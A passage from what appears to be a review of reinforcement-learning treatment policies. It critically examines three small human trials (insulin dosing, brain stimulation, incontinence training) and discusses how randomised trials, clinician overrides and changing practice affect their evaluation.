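Some researchers learn a simulator from records and train the policy inside it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, using data from 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, before testing their policy on people. The simulator predicted blood glucose with an average error of 2.1 mmol/L in the internal test and 2.3 mmol/L in an external one. Each error is about a third of the width of the target range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

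These errors are for predictions under the doses doctors chose. If doctors gave more insulin to patients whose glucose was hard to control, the model could predict those patients' glucose accurately and still underestimate how much extra insulin would lower another patient's glucose. Wang and colleagues limited this risk by also training the policy to imitate doctors' doses.

### Thirty-six people

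Wang and colleagues ran one of the three human trials in the review. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports another, in which a policy adjusted the electrical pulses that an implanted device delivers to the brain. The most recent trial, reported in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used an app to set training plans for men who leaked urine after prostate surgery. The three trials tested their policies on 36 people in total.

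| Treatment | Patients | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin for type 2 diabetes | 16 | 5 days | The same patients' first day | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | 4 | Sessions at monthly visits | Constant stimulation | Similar control of symptoms, with less energy |
| Training for incontinence | 16 | 3 months | The same patients beforehand | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

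The insulin trial met its goal, and the time patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 86%. But the trial had no control group, and the patients had entered hospital specifically to improve their glucose control. Five days of ordinary specialist care, with hospital meals, would probably have lowered their glucose too. In the records, the policy's doses differed from the clinicians' by only 1.1 units on average, so a control group might have received much the same treatment.

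None of the 16 patients had a severe episode of low blood sugar. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if each patient's risk were 17%, a trial of this size would have no episodes about 5% of the time.

Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared the policy with 15 physicians, using doses set by an expert panel as the reference. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. In a separate blinded comparison, experts preferred the policy's plan to the treating physician's about 65% of the time. These tests measure agreement with experts, who may share mistaken beliefs about a treatment, but such tests are a sensible safeguard before a first trial.

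The brain-stimulation study had better data than ordinary records provide. Gao and colleagues collected it during clinic visits, and their method allows for early sessions in which a controller sets the stimulation strength at random within a permitted range. Random settings cover more of the possible actions, and clinicians' unrecorded impressions can't influence them. After each visit, the researchers could use the new data to improve the policy offline and choose which version to test next.

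They also compared the predictions of their off-policy evaluation with the results when patients used the policies, and they report that it estimated and ranked those results accurately. Such checks on people are rare, but this one was easier than it would be in sepsis because sessions are short and the same patients return for more. The energy saving is also better established than the finding of similar symptom control, since the device's energy use can be measured directly, while a trial of four people could easily miss a moderate worsening of symptoms.

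The incontinence trial is the hardest to interpret. Fan and colleagues note that symptoms after this surgery typically last 3 to 12 months, so some of the men would have improved over three months without the app. Other studies provide good evidence for the training itself, which is mainly pelvic floor exercises. To find out whether reinforcement learning added anything, a trial would need a second group using the same app with a fixed plan.

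The app's reward depends mainly on whether the patient does the exercises and keeps using the system, so a policy can earn a high reward without reducing leakage. Fan and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, and their study design does not support a stronger claim.

### What a randomised trial would settle

Two of these trials lacked the comparison that randomisation provides. If the shock unit randomly assigned each new patient to always-A or always-B, patients who looked better would be about equally common in both groups. If B's advantage came entirely from the clinicians' impressions, about two thirds of each group would recover. With about 930 patients in total, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in recovery rates of 0.67 versus 0.75 at the usual 5% significance level.

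Comparing patients' outcomes in a trial does not require the analyst to know the behaviour policy, estimate transition probabilities or assume that the states are Markov. A policy built on a false model can still be tested fairly, and if the model's errors made the policy worse, patients' outcomes will reflect that. The trial also tests the system as it runs in practice, with late test results and doses that nurses have not yet charted. Dropout can still bias the result if patients' reasons for leaving differ between the groups.

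Because of sampling error, a trial of a cautious policy can still need to be very large. If the diuretic policy really would reduce mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, a trial with the same 80% chance of success would need about 65,000 admissions, or nine years' worth at that hospital. Restricting the trial to patients who reach one of the two disputed states, where mortality is estimated to fall from 3.8% to 2.2%, would reduce the number to about 3,700. Most other patients would add noise and hardly any expected benefit. In 2019, 2,152 admissions qualified, so the hospital could finish the smaller trial in under two years.

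Clinicians may also override the policy's advice, and in the insulin trial they accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. If each patient had received four recommendations a day for five days, and each decision had been independent, only 13% of patients would have received the policy's doses throughout. The trial therefore measured the effect of doctors working with the policy, which is what a hospital would adopt, but not the value of π that the theorems describe.

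Overrides also make a real benefit harder to detect. Suppose the vasopressin rule as a whole multiplied the odds of death by 0.81, the factor found in the records. Mortality would fall from about 41% to 36%, and a trial would need some 3,000 patients to detect the difference. If clinicians rejected half of the recommendations that would have changed their treatment, the benefit would be roughly half as large and the trial would need about 12,000 patients.

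How often clinicians override a system can change as they get used to it. Wang and colleagues asked endocrinologists to assess the policy's insulin plans at the bedside. Fewer adopted the plans at first than at a second review at least two weeks later, when adoption reached 77.5%. Clinicians who treat both groups in a trial may also begin to apply the advice to control patients, which reduces the measured difference between the groups. Assigning whole hospitals to one group or the other limits this but usually requires more patients.

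A trial also compares the policy with the care given when and where the trial takes place. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that changes in practice can make sepsis tools less accurate and harder to transfer. Kalimouttou and colleagues report that vasopressin use has already increased. If clinicians started it in 80% of patients instead of 31%, the rule would change few treatments and improve little on current care, even if its recommendations were as good as before. An uncertainty set can allow for a changed population, but only within limits that someone has to choose.

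Adopting the policy itself changes practice. The diuretic policy's description of a patient includes recent treatments. In the original records, a diuretic the day before meant that a clinician had examined the patient and judged the drug worthwhile. Once clinicians follow the policy, a diuretic the day before may mean only that the policy recommended it. The same recorded state would then describe a different mix of patients, with different transition probabilities from those learned from the original records.
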